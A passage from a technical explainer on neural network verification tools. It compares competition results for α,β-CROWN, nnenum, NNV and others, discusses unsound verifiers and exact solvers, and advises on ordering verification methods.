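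| Tool | Strict rule | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox samples inputs and refines the most extreme results, so it can report that a property holds but cannot prove it. On the sentence classifiers, it reported that 795 of the 1,080 properties held, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647, so at most 433 could hold.

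On the benchmark with 100 image classes, NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as true, which gave it the best score there under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 properties, so the two tools' results must conflict on at least 19. When the organisers applied the tolerance, they counted 19 of NNV's results as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN then had the top score on every regular benchmark. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, according to its developers, which may explain the conflict.

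A verifier can finish the competition with no recorded errors and still be unsound. In most benchmarks nobody knows the correct answers in advance, so an incorrect proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. A high share of solved properties is therefore informative only if the tool's proofs are trustworthy.

### Where exact solvers still help

nnenum is a useful comparison because it relies heavily on linear programs and ran without a GPU, on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores. It is not a pure LP method, since it first tries cheaper approximations. The table, based on the results in Kaulen and colleagues, counts only proofs of true properties.

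| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved by nnenum | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 139 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 39 | 39 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 340 | 433 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 125 | 131 |
| Object recognition under camera motion | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 50 | 94 |
| Boolean formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 9 | 50 |
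| Database and video-streaming systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 22 | 194 |

The two tools tie on the first two benchmarks, where nnenum also found every counterexample. Linear programs are fast enough for small networks like these, so a GPU is unnecessary. But nnenum proved fewer than a fifth of the true properties about Boolean formulas, even though those networks are also small. Overall solve rates can be misleading because they combine proofs with counterexamples. On the networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, nnenum solved 12.8% of the instances and α,β-CROWN solved 85.0%, but nnenum proved 19 properties and α,β-CROWN proved only 22. Nearly all of the difference came from counterexamples, of which nnenum found 4 and α,β-CROWN found 131.

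Exact solvers can also compute intermediate bounds for faster methods. For the small fully connected digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues used 80% of the available time to compute some of these bounds with mixed-integer programs on 16 processor threads, then ran branch and bound with β-CROWN in the remaining time. In such networks, CROWN's intermediate bounds grow looser from layer to layer because each layer's bounds depend on those before it. Mixed-integer programs can stop this looseness from accumulating, but each neuron needs two of them, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit. That is manageable for a few hundred neurons, but Wang and colleagues found that it does not scale beyond very small networks of this type.

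α,β-CROWN makes similar use of exact solvers. On smaller networks, it passes the tuned intermediate bounds to a mixed-integer solver. The winning tool therefore still requires a licence for Gurobi, a commercial solver, on some benchmarks.

### Choosing a method

The methods work best in sequence, since the faster ones can settle many properties before the slower ones start. An attack comes first, because a single counterexample disproves a property. One pass of CROWN follows, and then α-CROWN for the properties that remain. On the ResNet, the attack and one pass of CROWN leave only 7 of the 1,000 images for branch and bound, compared with 574 on ConvSmall. Running these two steps on a sample of images therefore gives a quick estimate of how many more images a longer search could settle.

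If many images remain undecided, branch and bound with β-CROWN is the natural next step for a ReLU network with thousands of neurons, even without a GPU. For networks with few varying inputs, splitting the input region may work better. A mixed-integer solver is worth trying when only a few dozen neurons are unstable, or when a small fully connected network has loose intermediate bounds. Solving linear programs throughout the search tree was slow in all of the 2021 comparisons, so they are better kept for subproblems that tuned bounds cannot settle.
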